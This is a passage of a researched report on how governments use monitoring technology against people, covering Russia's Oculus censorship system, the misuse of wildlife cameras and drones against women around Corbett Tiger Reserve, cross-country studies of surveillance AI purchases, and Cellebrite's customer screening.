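In February 2022 GRFC managers demonstrated a prototype that they said recognised cuts on wrists, prohibited symbols and people riding on the outside of trains, and identified a person wearing a mask. They showed no results for protests. Staff were still labelling training pictures that summer, and the leaked files contain no sign of a launch.

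The hackers' documents end in 2022, but in February 2023 the GRFC told the newspaper Vedomosti that Oculus was running at full scale. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia's media watchdog launches search system of banned content Oculus* (2023) lists what the agency says Oculus detects: extremist themes, calls for illegal mass rallies, suicide, drug promotion, "LGBT propaganda" and other violations. *Russia takes next step in domestic internet surveillance* (2023), by DFRLab, a US research group that studies disinformation, reports plans for a 2025 version that would let operators add new classes of violation. All of this is the operator's account. No public court file or blocking order shows Oculus at work the way the 2019 documents show SEUSLAB's tool.

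The GRFC's main claim was that Oculus could analyse 200,000 images a day, compared with about 200 for an employee. At that rate, if nobody checked its flags, it would replace about 1,000 people, close to the number the GRFC already had searching for banned material. But social networks carry far more than 200,000 images a day. VKontakte has 92.5 million monthly users, so Oculus could analyse one image a day for every 460 of them. A person or another program must therefore choose which images it analyses. If the GRFC gives it images from accounts that staff already watch, Oculus saves labour in monitoring known critics but does not search the whole Russian internet.

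No accuracy figures for Oculus are public, but the leak contains some for its sister module, which searches text. In January 2022 human checkers confirmed 79% of that module's flags for child pornography and 72% for drugs. They confirmed 14% of its flags for the Islamic State and 20% for Right Sector, a Ukrainian nationalist group, compared with 27% and 30% for the GRFC's older keyword lists. The module was worst where a post's meaning depends on the writer's attitude, since a news report about the Islamic State shares most of its vocabulary with propaganda. Mockery of the president poses a similar problem. Much better models have appeared since, so the figures are a poor guide to what the GRFC could build today.

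The same agencies have a record of announcing more than they deliver, or of never finishing projects. According to Global Voices' *Russia Launches 'Predictive System' for Monitoring Protest Activity Online* (2015), a pro-government think tank launched a system for predicting protests that year, and experts immediately doubted it. The FSB's planned AI media tracker, named PAUK ("spider"), was never delivered, according to OCCRP's *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media*. A machine-learning specialist who sat on the GRFC's expert council told IStories that total automated censorship was feasible but absurdly expensive, and "a great excuse to steal from the budget". He thought several hundred badly paid moderators would do the job for less.

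The GRFC was already contributing to repression before the software was ready. Its staff used keyword searches, a commercial monitoring service named Brand Analytics and spreadsheets. According to an internal report cited by Meduza, they found 169,000 "fakes" about the war and 40,000 calls to protest in roughly the first ten months of the invasion. IStories' *How Roskomnadzor Protects Putin's Power* (2023) describes reports to the presidential administration on local protests, including a rally against hospital cuts and a picket to save an aquarium in Murmansk. Staff also sent links directly to a senior prosecutor.

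Public reporting gives no separate budget for Oculus in 2025 or 2026, nor any later performance figure. In November 2026 Meduza's *Russia rolls out AI-powered Internet traffic filtering system* (2026) reported that Roskomnadzor had spent 2.27 billion roubles on machine learning for a different system, its national traffic filter. That is five times the 2022 to 2024 plan for Oculus. The filter blocks connections and does not analyse images. Public reporting does not show whether Oculus has become a routine expense inside a larger budget or the regulator has decided that blocking sources is more useful than analysing their content.

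### Who could have refused

The vendors are Russian, so no foreign licensing requirement or refusal could block the sales, and domestic checks on the buyer are weak. *On New Methods, Regulations, and Technologies for Surveillance of Foreign Citizens*, Troitskiy's report for the human rights organisation Memorial, describes the wider surveillance system as secret and unaccountable, and notes that the European Court of Human Rights has condemned Russian surveillance practices several times. The court has had no jurisdiction over new Russian actions since September 2022.

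Some refusals happened anyway. In 2020 a GRFC employee suggested approaching neural network experts on a friendly basis, and a colleague predicted an obscene reply because there was no money and IT people disliked Roskomnadzor. Foreign restrictions also had some indirect effect. A GRFC manager wrote that "sanctions pressure" made it hard to set a deadline for Vepr ("wild boar"), a companion system meant to forecast unrest, and that the specialists who could build it were busy with war work. The FSB had planned to base its media tracker on technology from American companies. Export rules can therefore raise the price of chips, models and skilled labour for a state that builds its own tools, and perhaps delay its work, though freely downloadable models weaken these effects. The rules do not let anyone abroad see what the finished tool does.

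Yandex, the dominant Russian search engine, raised the GRFC's limit to 300,000 search queries a day and gave it access to Toloka, a service for labelling training data. Yandex was in a better position to resist than a small contractor, but a Russian company that refused Roskomnadzor would face a risk that a European exporter does not.

### Is this repurposing?

A GRFC employee who uses Oculus to find a cartoon of Putin as a crab is using the tool as intended. The buyer asked for a tool that finds such cartoons, every bidder could see in the tender that disrespect was on the list of content to detect, and the company accepted the work. An auditor who compared the tool's output with its specification would find no breach.

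SEUSLAB is a harder case. Rabchevsky's list of the crimes that police pursue with his product doesn't include blasphemy, so the 2019 charges look like repurposing when judged by the vendor's description. They don't when judged by Russian law, because the authorities classed the post as extremism, which is what police buy such software to find.

The main change in Russia was in the legal meaning of harm. Suppose that in 2012 a supplier had sold Roskomnadzor a search tool under a contract that limited it to "content prohibited by Russian law". The supplier might have had child abuse images and drug recipes in mind. Ten years later the same clause would have covered calls to protest, insults to the president and reports of civilian deaths in Ukraine, and Roskomnadzor could have searched for all of it without breaching the contract. Tunisia's Decree-Law 54 has the same effect on any tool that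 looks for "false news". A contract can guard against this by describing the harm itself, for example sexual images of children, and by ending when the customer's government widens the relevant law. A contract between Roskomnadzor and a Russian firm is unlikely to include such terms.

The objection to Oculus is that its specification treats lawful criticism as a harm. "Repurposing" is the wrong word for this because it implies that the tool once had an acceptable purpose. International human rights law provides a standard for judging the specification. The UN Human Rights Committee has said since 2011 that heads of state are legitimately subject to criticism, and Russia is a party to the treaty that the committee interprets.

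*Counter-Extremism in 2025* (2026), by the SOVA Center, a Russian group that tracks these prosecutions, says the extremism laws were designed from the start as a "universal mechanism of politicized law enforcement", though it adds that they have not become fully universal. "Repurposing" is therefore a poor description even of the laws. It describes the register somewhat better, because the government introduced the register to protect children and then used a similar system to block Navalny's blog.

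A wider legal definition can also apply to old posts. According to SOVA Center's *Anti-Extremism Lawmaking in 2025* (2026), Russian authorities treat an old post as a continuing violation under the administrative offence of inciting hatred for as long as it stays online. A program that can search years of posts is therefore more useful to police in Russia than in a country where the time limit for bringing a case runs from the day of posting. Bacchi reported that by 2021 some rights activists were urging people to delete their old posts or leave social media.

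## Corbett Tiger Reserve: wildlife cameras and drones used on people

The forest department at Corbett Tiger Reserve, in the north Indian state of Uttarakhand, counts tigers with camera traps, which take a picture when an animal walks past. Hardly anyone disputes this use. India's 2018 tiger census used 26,838 such cameras, a world record, according to Ray's *Misuse of camera traps, drones to pry into lives*. Some forest staff at Corbett also used the cameras and the reserve's drones to watch women, though nobody there had ordered a tool for that purpose. By contrast, the buyers of Russia's Oculus ordered a tool that finds cartoons of the president.

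Most of the evidence comes from Trishant Simlai, a wildlife biologist turned social scientist at the University of Cambridge, who published it with colleagues in *The Gendered Forest* (Environment and Planning F, 2024). Simlai told Mongabay India (2025) that he did 14 months of fieldwork between October 2018 and December 2019. He interviewed 270 people living around the reserve.

### What villagers and forest staff described

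Women from nearby villages go into the forest every day for firewood, grass and herbs, which they have a legal right to collect. They also go there to talk, smoke and sing away from their families, and some go to escape violence at home.

Several times, staff deliberately flew drones low over women from the Van Gujjar herding community who were carrying firewood and grass home on their heads. The women dropped their loads and ran for cover, according to passages of the paper quoted in Down To Earth. *Negotiating The Gaze* (2019), an early field report by Simlai, describes a woman who tripped and hurt herself while trying to hide from a drone.

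Mongabay India reports that the drone team turned up unannounced in villages of marginalised castes. Team members sometimes falsely claimed that the drones could recognise faces and were linked to people's identity cards. Some staff told Simlai that the aim was to create an "atmosphere of terror". The same team asked the headman for permission before flying over villages of mostly privileged castes.

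The best-known incident happened in 2017, before Simlai's fieldwork began. A camera trap on the edge of the reserve photographed an autistic woman relieving herself in a place that residents used because their village had no toilets. She was a Dalit, a member of the castes once called "untouchable". Forest staff shared the picture on local WhatsApp and Facebook groups. Accounts differ on whether a permanent forest guard took part or only temporary workers. Dawn's *Wildlife monitoring tech used to harass, spy on women in India* (2024) quotes one villager as saying, "We broke and set fire to every camera trap we could find." Banerjee's *Uttrakhand* (2024) reports that the villagers also threatened to burn down a forest station.

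Other misuse was pettier. Residents told Simlai that forest watchers, the department's temporary staff, would say "we are watching you through the cameras" and demand small bribes, or part of the load from people who had no money. A ranger said that his colleagues went straight to the police when a camera photographed a couple engaged in "romance". Simlai saw one officer identify two men in a picture as criminals because of their clothes, although staff told the officer that the department had hired the men to dig a canal. Some husbands asked to see the pictures of their wives, and many local men liked the cameras because the women came home sooner.

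The women could not tell what the cameras recorded or who looked at the results. When they saw one, they stopped talking and singing, though they sing to warn tigers and elephants that people are coming. Some walked into denser, unfamiliar forest to avoid the cameras. Others spent time adjusting their clothes to cover their legs, which left less time to gather wood. In 2019 one woman told Simlai that she was afraid of the cameras driving her into unfamiliar places, and in 2024 a tiger killed her. Another woman ran in front of a camera when her husband beat her, so that he would not follow.

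### What the evidence can support

Fieldwork like this is good at showing practices, fears and how people interpret a device. Simlai saw some of the practices himself, and forest staff described others that reflected badly on them, which they are unlikely to have invented. He also observed women changing their behaviour near cameras, so the finding does not rest on interviews alone. Camera-trap data would have missed much of this, because a woman who takes another path does not appear in the pictures.

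The study cannot show how common any of this was. Ethnographers usually choose people for what they know, not at random, so even a precise count among the 270 people in the study would reveal little about all the villages around Corbett, and even less about India's other reserves. "Multiple incidents" with drones could mean three in 14 months or one a week. Simlai has complained that some headlines gave the impression of a state order to spy on women, and said that he never used the word "spy" in the paper.

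The effect on deaths is even less certain. The women, who know the forest well, think they surprise more tigers when they are quieter, and they are probably right. But the woman who died in 2024 might have met the tiger anyway. Showing that the cameras caused deaths would require attack records from before and after the cameras arrived, and from places with and without them. The comparison would also have to account for tiger numbers, since Corbett's are among the highest in the world.

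There is better evidence on how often wildlife cameras in general photograph people. *Human Bycatch* (Sandbrook, Luque-Lora and Adams, 2018) reports a survey of researchers who had published camera-trap studies, with 235 replies about projects in 65 countries. Cameras had photographed people in 90.1% of the projects, though only 8.1% had set out to do so. Of the respondents, 44.3% had used pictures of people doing something illegal, for example by sending patrols or informing the authorities. About a third had pictures of something the person would probably have wanted to keep private. Only 26.6% had decided in advance what to do with pictures of people.

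The survey went to researchers who publish, and about a quarter of those contacted chose to answer. Forest departments and rangers, who have more reason to look for people, are mostly missing from it. It therefore shows that material that could be abused as it was in Corbett exists almost everywhere, but not how often anyone abuses it. Jaime Paneque-Gálvez of Mexico's national university, whom Science Media Centre Spain asked to comment on the Corbett study, thought the same could be happening in many other places.

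### How the authorities and conservationists replied

Saket Badola, the reserve's director, called the allegations "absurd" in The Independent's *Wildlife camera traps used to spy on and harass women*. He said the reserve used drones mainly for rescues and for following animals that came near villages. He also said villagers had never complained about the cameras, which the reserve had used since 2006, although anyone could go to its staff, the district administration or the police.

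Villagers showed their objection by burning the cameras. Simlai says there were no formal complaints because the department would first ask the woman what she was doing in the forest. R.K. Mishra, the state's chief wildlife warden, responded in a similar way, saying that people were not allowed where the cameras stood and that officials were investigating how the women came to be there. People may be barred from some camera sites, but cameras also stand in the reserve's buffer zone, where some human activity is legal. Even trespassing would not excuse anyone for circulating the photograph.

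Mishra also accused Simlai of breaking the terms of his research permit by not sharing sensitive findings with the department, which is a different question from whether the drone flights happened. Simlai answered that the permit covered a separate study of the department's own staff, and that he needed no permission to talk to people in villages outside the reserve.

The department ordered an inquiry and put Badola in charge of it, although he runs the reserve and had publicly dismissed the claims. Pioneer Edge's *USCW takes cognisance of alleged privacy breach in CTR camera trap case* reports that the chairperson of the Uttarakhand State Commission for Women demanded an investigation report and strict action against the employee who had shared the picture. Neither the department nor the commission appears to have published any result.

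Weak accountability is a matter of degree, and India's courts do examine how officials run Corbett. In November 2025 the Supreme Court of India ruled on ecological damage at the reserve, after appointing an expert committee to investigate it. A Dalit woman would find it much harder to bring a complaint about one photograph before that court.

Rajiv Bhartari, a former director of the reserve, was more open than the serving officials. He said that misuse of the pictures was always possible and that good managers should welcome such research, but he did not believe that anyone had ever placed cameras to photograph people. However, activists and gatherers interviewed for the study said that some staff hid cameras in the dry stream beds that women use as paths, according to NDTV's *Wildlife Cameras Surveil Women Without Consent In Corbett National Park* (2024).

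Simlai said in 2025 that conservation organisations in India had stayed "surprisingly silent", although researchers had told him privately that the same things happened at their sites. Fauna and Flora International, a British charity, asked him to help write guidelines for its projects abroad. Mishra had promised to take the villagers "into confidence", but no public record shows new rules for the cameras or drones at Corbett.

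### What image recognition adds

Very little AI was involved. Motion sensors triggered the cameras, people piloted the drones, and a staff member with a phone spread the photograph. The claim about facial recognition was a lie, though it may have frightened people as much as real facial recognition would have.

The reserve owned one system with automated analysis, the e-Eye, a set of tall towers with thermal and infrared cameras along the southern boundary. An Indian company, Binomial Solutions, designed it. According to Mongabay (2016), an operator sets the points for each swivelling camera to watch, and the system checks them for anything that needs enforcement. The environment minister told the Parliament of India that the pilot had been a success. Bhartari was less sure that the towers and drones worked better than patrols on foot. He said the screens were convenient for persuading a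 visiting minister that "everything is under vigil". The incidents that Simlai describes involve camera traps and drones, not the towers.

Newer camera traps run image recognition on the device. TrailGuard AI, a small camera that the conservation group RESOLVE helped develop, sorts its images into eight classes, including "humans", and sends selected ones over the phone network, long-range radio or satellite. According to RESOLVE's *A new publication features TrailGuard AI camera-alert system*, the designers first built it to detect poachers and turned it into a wildlife detector "simply by updating the AI model". Another update could presumably turn it back into a poacher detector, and a villager looking at the camera would see no difference.

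In a trial at Dudhwa, another Indian tiger reserve, one of these cameras photographed a group of men with a gun and knives on two nights. The second time, they seemed to be carrying a dead deer. *Mitigating human–wildlife conflict and monitoring endangered tigers* reports that forest officials quickly identified the men from the transmitted pictures. The alerts led to their arrest a few weeks later, according to Clemson University, whose student deployed the cameras. The camera was working as its makers intended.

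With an ordinary camera trap, someone usually has to collect the memory card and go through the pictures, which can take weeks. Real-time alerts let a guard reach a person who is still in the forest. This greatly helps a ranger facing armed men, but it is worse for a woman collecting firewood, because a watcher who wants a share of it can find her there.

Better accuracy would not solve this. Suppose that 200 villagers who may lawfully gather wood and one poacher pass a camera in a month. A perfect human detector would send 201 correct alerts, 200 of them about people who had done nothing wrong. The category "human" is too broad, so the forest guard has to decide who in it is a suspect, as the officer did with the two canal diggers. With hate speech, much of the trouble came instead from classifiers that put posts in the wrong category.

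The same recognition software can also protect people. In 2019 Simlai proposed that software blur human figures before anyone looks at the pictures. A department that only wants to count tigers could go further and have the camera immediately delete every picture of a person. Some projects already delete such pictures after sorting them, and one database in the 2018 survey never stores them.

A reserve that is also trying to catch poachers will not agree to delete every picture of people. It could, for instance, keep only those taken at night, or only those from core areas where nobody may gather wood. With the night setting, the Dudhwa cameras would still have recorded the armed men, who came at night. But the forest department would control the settings, so villagers would have to trust it or find someone outside the department to check.

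### Logging, mining and fishing

Governments also use software to search satellite images for illegal logging and mining, and ships' tracking signals for illegal fishing. Neither Simlai's study nor the 2018 survey covers these systems, so neither shows whether any government has used one against local people or activists, though a well-documented case may exist elsewhere.

Satellite monitoring would probably cause harm in a different way from the cameras at Corbett. An ordinary satellite image does not show a woman's face, so it cannot be used for the same kind of voyeurism or blackmail. It shows a cleared plot, but not who has a customary right to clear it. A monitoring system could therefore count a family's field and a timber company's clearing as the same offence, and officials could pursue only the family without any change to the software. Camera monitoring can also group very different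 activities together. Researchers in a Sumatran national park used a camera network to estimate the daily pattern of "illegal human presence", which included people gathering forest products as well as armed poachers. Whoever holds ship-tracking data could presumably follow a protest vessel as easily as a trawler.

In most of the documented cases in Simlai's field that involve satellites and mapping, communities use the tools themselves instead of being watched with them. Communities in the Brazilian and Peruvian Amazon fly drones to record illegal miners and loggers, and villagers in Indonesia map their land from the air to fight land grabs. The Van Gujjars, whose women ran from the drones at Corbett, now use satellite images, GPS and drones to support claims under India's Forest Rights Act, though officials must still accept those claims.

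### Would the published principles have prevented it?

Sandbrook, Clark and colleagues give the fullest guidance in *Principles for the socially responsible use of conservation monitoring technology and data* (2021). They ask users of such equipment to recognise that it can affect people, use it only where necessary and proportionate, assess all its effects on people beforehand, seek the consent of those it may observe, be open and accountable, respect people's rights and vulnerabilities, and protect the data. Simlai is a co-author, and the paper draws on his unpublished findings from India. The principles should therefore fit Corbett well, which makes the places where they don't more instructive.

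The rules would most clearly have prevented the harm to the woman in the 2017 photograph. Anyone who had asked the women of the village would have learned that people used the spot as a toilet. If the camera had gone up anyway, the rules on data would have kept the picture from spreading, since they call for prompt deletion of unneeded material and suggest deleting human images automatically. Simlai says that even the lowest-ranking forest staff across India can see camera-trap pictures, so deletion would have to happen inside the camera, or at least before staff could open the files.

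The principles are much weaker against the drone flights. Chasing women with a drone fails any test of necessity, but the pilots knew they were not tracking elephants, and a document that advises against harm will not stop people who intend it. For accountability, the principles recommend signs, contact details and continued monitoring of the effects. These would give a victim somebody to call but no way to make that person act. Flight logs open to someone outside the department, with penalties for misuse, would have had a better chance of stopping the pilots. Rosaleen Duffy, a conservation scholar at the University of Sheffield, made a similar point when she asked for "clear consequences for anyone misusing them".

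The women were silent partly because they did not know what the cameras could do, and honest information might have helped. In a village on the northern edge of the reserve, where residents had agreed to the cameras, a young woman told Simlai that she sang and danced in front of them, hoping somebody in Dehradun, the state capital, would watch. When herders feared that the Snow Leopard Trust's cameras could see into their homes, the conservation charity calmed them by showing them the pictures.

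In the 2018 survey, however, projects that informed local people met no less interference with their cameras than projects that didn't. Some may have started informing people only after the interference began, which would hide any benefit. Information also has to come from someone credible, and at Corbett the people explaining the technology sometimes lied about it.

The drone team at Corbett asked permission from the headmen of privileged villages. A village meeting might well have approved the cameras too, since many men wanted them and, as Sandbrook and colleagues note, few women attend such consultations. Under a rule that the men alone could satisfy, the surveillance of women would have become official. Women would need to give or refuse consent separately, and be able to withdraw it.

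Good consultation also brings out questions that planners miss. *Building trust with marginalized communities in participatory acoustic monitoring through dynamic consent* reports that residents asked whether a sound recorder would record their conversations while they serviced it, and whether a hunter who looked after one would get into trouble with the forest guards. Mordecai Ogada, a Kenyan ecologist, thinks consent is irrelevant because nobody willingly lets strangers put a camera near their home. He would keep researchers' cameras off community land.

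The larger gap is in who has to follow the principles. They advise researchers and charities not to make a practice of giving governments pictures of people, but at Corbett the government owned the cameras. They also accept that law enforcement may sometimes watch people without consent, and a forest guard can call almost anything he does law enforcement. The conservation journal Oryx has included the principles in its ethical standards for authors, along with a code for camera traps that Koustubh Sharma of the Snow Leopard Trust and colleagues published in 2020. The journal can reject papers that breach these standards, but this does not affect forest watchers, who do not submit papers. *Principles for navigating responsible use of AI for conservation* (2026) extends the framework to AI and adds that a person's picture is difficult to remove from a model once a developer has trained on it,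 a problem that did not arise at Corbett.

Simlai proposes two ways to close the gap. Conservation organisations introduced much of this technology to the government, so they could insist on oversight and staff training when they hand it over. That would work for donated cameras and training, but not for an Indian product like the e-Eye or for trail cameras that anyone can buy. He also wants Indian law to regulate surveillance in forests, and argues that covertly photographing people may already violate their constitutional rights to equality, freedom, and life and liberty. Unlike a journal's code, a law would bind the forest department, and a woman could rely on it without first explaining why she was in the forest.

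## What cross-country studies show

Most known cases of misuse came to light because something went wrong and somebody was there to see it. Hackers got into the GRFC's network, for example, and Simlai spent 14 months doing fieldwork around Corbett. An election commission that monitors incitement for two months, deletes the data and closes the office rarely gets a long article. So even a large collection of cases cannot show how often governments repurpose harm-monitoring tools. Twenty established cases would mean that misuse is normal if 25 agencies own such tools, but rare if 2,000 do.

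Documented cases also miss a lot of misuse. Police in a state with weak accountability can abuse a tool for years without leaving a court file or a news story, so the best-documented abuses may come from countries where reporters and researchers can still work. Privacy International's global report presents its evidence as examples, such as facial recognition in Brazil and the United Kingdom and spyware in Egypt, El Salvador and Mexico. Examples suit a report on abuses, but they can't be used to calculate how often abuse occurs.

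A complete list of deployments would help, but it would not be enough to tell whether surveillance tools lead to more arrests. Governments facing protests have more reason both to buy these tools and to arrest people, so purchases and arrests would rise together even if the tools had no effect.

### Unrest and police purchases in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tried to separate cause from effect in China. They matched almost three million contracts from 2013 to 2019, listed in the finance ministry's database of government purchases, with 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial recognition software. This gave them about 28,000 contracts with the police and other public security agencies. In one, a municipal police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people. They measured unrest with GDELT, a database that software compiles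 from news reports, and found 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020.

One study tested whether unrest leads police to buy facial recognition. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much something varies, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest increased.

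Another factor could still drive both unrest and police purchases, such as an economic boom that brings labour disputes and bigger police budgets. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather but does not depend on police budgets. They used a selection algorithm to find the combinations of 18 weather measurements that best predicted unrest. Police purchases also followed the unrest that the weather predicted, and the estimated effect was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

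Weather alone did not predict unrest well, so the economists combined it with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China on the same day. They reasoned that rain matters only on days when people might protest at all. That is sensible, but it means the result depends on national waves of protest as well as local weather.

Their second question was whether the software reduces unrest. They could not simply compare prefectures with more and less of it, because the restless ones buy more. Instead they asked whether conditions that normally bring people out had a weaker effect where the police had already built up a stock of AI contracts. In their basic estimate,

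effect of protest-prone conditions on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × *S*,

where *S* is the size of that stock, in standard deviations above the average. A police force one standard deviation above average therefore cuts the effect by a quarter, from 0.92 to 0.69. The margin of error is wide, running from about zero to about half. Where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by at least half. Cameras without the software made no detectable difference.

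Beraja and colleagues also tested whether well-run or modern local governments simply had less unrest. If so, AI contracts with hospitals, schools and other bodies outside the police should have shown the same pattern, but they had no clear effect. Past unrest did not explain the result either, and accounting for police hiring left it almost unchanged. But police forces that invest heavily in software may also be recruiting informers or detaining organisers earlier, which the contracts would not show.

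The data also count events reported in the news, which censors influence. Censorship probably does not explain the results, because they were similar for protests, demands and threats, which censors presumably treat differently. The economists do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

### Who buys facial recognition, and from whom

Chinese companies that won police contracts after local unrest became about three times as likely to start exporting. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) tracked exports by starting from a bibliography that Steven Feldstein compiled for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, and then searching company websites and news reports. They found 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, with sellers in 36 countries and buyers in 136. China had 250 deals and the United States 215.

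A deal in this database is not evidence of abuse. The deals include a Chinese "safe city" system in Laos, but also German security equipment for a bridge and Israeli software that Brazil's federal police used against drug smugglers. Some buyers are private companies. Secret sales are missing, although the economists point out that firms publicly announce sales even to governments with poor reputations.

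The main analysis covers the 100 largest economies. The averages per buying country look like this:

| Deals per country | 48 mature democracies | 52 autocracies and weak democracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all sellers | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies buy more than twice as much surveillance AI as autocracies and weak democracies. Autocracies and weak democracies are "more likely" to import it only relative to their imports of other advanced technologies, such as robotics, and after adjusting for national income and distance. The difference is then two to three percentage points.

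An autocracy or weak democracy was about 22 percentage points more likely than a mature democracy to buy surveillance AI from China, relative to other advanced technologies. The margin of error runs from about 2 to 42 points. American exports showed no such pattern. Three of the 23 American companies in the data had publicly restricted their sales, but the pattern in Chinese exports predated the first of these policies in 2018.

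In autocracies and weak democracies, a one-standard-deviation rise in unrest made a Chinese deal in the same year 7 to 10 percentage points more likely, though the lowest of these estimates is only borderline significant. There was no such increase in mature democracies or in purchases from the United States.

"Unrest" is a much broader category here than in the study of China. It covers 12 of GDELT's 20 main event types, including coercion and investigations, and one sample headline is about police in Laos arresting eight activists who were planning protests. Crackdowns therefore count as unrest, so the finding may partly reflect governments buying surveillance in years when they are already arresting people.

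### What happens to the buyers' institutions

Beraja and colleagues measured how elections changed between the mid-2000s and about 2020, using an index that covers whether the opposition can run, whether the media are biased, whether voting is peaceful and whether monitors attend. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, elections got worse in those that bought more Chinese AI in years of high unrest. Mature democracies that bought it showed no consistent decline.

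The economists say that a government's move towards tighter control may cause both the purchases and the decline, so they do not claim that one caused the other. Some retellings have been less careful. A New Zealand website that republished an opinion piece by Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman wrote in its summary that China's exports "are eroding democratic institutions".

Of these countries, 21 bought an above-median amount of Chinese AI during unrest, and one of them became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the other 23. These numbers are so small that a gap at least this large in the same direction would turn up about one time in nine even if the purchases had nothing to do with democratisation.

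### Does the tool add anything?

A repressive government under pressure might buy more of everything. The software would then be a symptom of repression and add little to it.

Autocracies and weak democracies did not import more of other advanced technologies in years of unrest, and Chinese investment in their infrastructure did not rise. But their imports of Chinese weapons followed a similar pattern to their AI imports. These governments therefore seem to buy more of whatever helps them coerce people, and a country-level study can't separate the effects of the AI from those of the weapons. Elections also got worse in the countries that bought American AI during unrest, although that estimate is less certain. This suggests that the buyer's intentions matter more than which country supplies the AI.

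The best evidence that the tool itself has an effect is the Chinese result on unrest, particularly the contrast between police and non-police purchases. But China has an unusually large apparatus for acting on what the software finds. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) points to China's neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations, which have long reached into everyday life. A government that buys the software without such a network may get much less from it.

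Carrozza and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite. They think imported packages may matter most in countries that are still becoming autocratic, because such countries can now buy what China took decades to build. They offer no measurements to support this judgment. They may be right about governments that have plenty of police but little information, but a list of faces will not do much for a government with too few officers to act on it.

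The China Dissent Monitor, a Freedom House project, has recorded a growing number of protests even as surveillance has grown. That is a useful check on exaggerated claims, but it does not contradict the earlier finding that the software prevents some protests. If grievances would have raised the number of protests by half, and the software prevented a quarter of that larger total, the number would still rise by 12.5%.

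*Can Big Brother Travel?* (2025), a University of Chicago thesis, examines countries that import Chinese surveillance products. It finds only limited support for the idea that the products reduce unrest, and suggests that protests may increase in the short term. Surveillance can make people angry, but if governments buy during unrest, as the trade study found, protests and purchases will rise together whatever effect the products have. The thesis is therefore weak evidence that the tools provoke protest, but it does give reason not to assume that the effect found in China will occur in importing countries.

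Some buyers probably have ordinary motives, such as reducing crime. Greitens (2020) found in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* that countries with high crime rates were more likely to adopt Chinese surveillance platforms, as were countries of strategic importance to China. Governments may buy the same system to reduce robberies or to reduce demonstrations, and a trade database would record both purchases the same way.

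### How many countries monitor speech

The studies of China and of trade mainly concern cameras and facial recognition. The closest count for speech is from Freedom House, where Shahbaz and Funk found in 2019 that at least 40 of the 65 countries they covered had advanced social media monitoring programmes. Of those, 15 had started or expanded one in the previous year. Police in 47 of the 65 countries had arrested people for political, social or religious speech online.

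These two totals show that monitoring and arrests were both common, but not whether they were connected. At least 22 countries must have had both, because the totals add up to 22 more than the 65 countries covered. But if monitoring and arrests were unrelated, about 29 countries would have had both by chance. Testing for a connection would require knowing which countries were on each list and what happened there before the monitoring began.

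Counts of AI surveillance in general have risen, partly because researchers have searched harder. Feldstein's 2019 bibliography covered 75 countries, and the trade study found buyers in 136. The difference does not measure growth, because the trade study also includes private buyers and draws on many more sources. Its data stop in 2021, so the present number is presumably higher. Feldstein (2022) noted in *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* that more open political systems were adopting these tools alongside entrenched autocracies.

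### From faces to posts and forests

The finding from China that cameras needed recognition software to have an effect probably also applies to monitoring speech. A ministry that stores millions of posts gains little until it has software to sort them or search for a name. The effect is unlikely to be the same size, because facial recognition only has to match two pictures of the same person, while a classifier for hate speech or "false news" has to judge meaning and gets it wrong far more often.

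The trade figures also miss speech tools that arrive as aid, come from domestic companies or cost nothing to download.

These studies are even less informative about environmental tools, because they measure protests and the quality of elections, and the harm at Corbett would have changed neither.

A better study of speech tools could compare prosecutions for online posts before and after police in each Russian region got SEUSLAB's software, with regions that had not yet bought it as a control group. Regions with more prosecutions may have bought it first, so the study would also need several years of earlier figures. It would also need the date each region's police got the software. The police are unlikely to publish these dates, but procurement records or a leak might reveal them.

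## Cellebrite and OpenAI: what a vendor can see and stop

A vendor knows when it delivered its software to a police force, without needing procurement records or a leak. How much it can learn afterwards depends largely on where the software runs. Cellebrite, an Israeli company, sells police forces on-premises tools that copy and sort the contents of seized phones. OpenAI runs ChatGPT as a hosted service, so it can read what users type. Both companies have cut off users over political surveillance.

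Cellebrite's products search one seized phone at a time instead of a whole population's posts, so they are not harm-monitoring tools in the strict sense. Gee (2026), the company's chief marketing officer, makes the same point in *Response Requested*, a letter to researchers. But police often use such tools at the next step, when an officer has found a post and wants to prove who wrote it. Cellebrite also promotes them for child abuse investigations, a purpose few people would object to. Researchers have documented the tools' misuse in unusual detail, which makes them a good test of how far a vendor can control equipment it no longer holds.

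### What Cellebrite says it checks

Police can take photos, contacts, messages and social media accounts from a phone, and sometimes deleted files and clues to where the owner has travelled, according to Privacy International's *An Arsenal of Surveillance* (2026). Gee says customers use Cellebrite's products in nearly three million investigations a year.

Cellebrite (2024) described its checks on customers in a statement first issued in December 2024 and later updated. It reviews where it does business every year, and more often when a country's politics shift, using indexes of democracy, human rights and the rule of law. An Ethics and Integrity Committee, set up in 2021, advises the board. The company follows American, European and British sanctions and export rules, and some governments separately require licences for such exports. Cellebrite's licence agreement with customers sets conditions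 on use, and the company can end its relationship with a customer who breaks them.

Cellebrite also says it has voluntarily stopped selling to customers in more than 60 countries since 2020. That is close to a third of the world's states, and some of those customers would probably have misused the tools. Researchers can't document abuses that these refusals prevented, so the documented cases make the company's screening look worse than it is.

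But outsiders can't judge the screening, because Cellebrite has not disclosed how it decides. In February 2026 Citizen Lab (2026), a University of Toronto group that researches digital surveillance, asked the company what criteria it uses, whether the committee reviews customers before a sale, and how many customers it had ever sanctioned. Cellebrite had not answered some of these questions when asked before.

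A review of countries will also miss misuse in states that score well on democracy indexes. Statewatch's *UK police using Israeli tools to scrape devices of pro-Palestine activists* (2026) reports that police in Manchester used Cellebrite's systems to collect messages from activists' phones. The United Kingdom would pass almost any test based on those indexes, though activists there at least have courts and newspapers that can question the police.

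### Serbia: a year from misuse to cut-off

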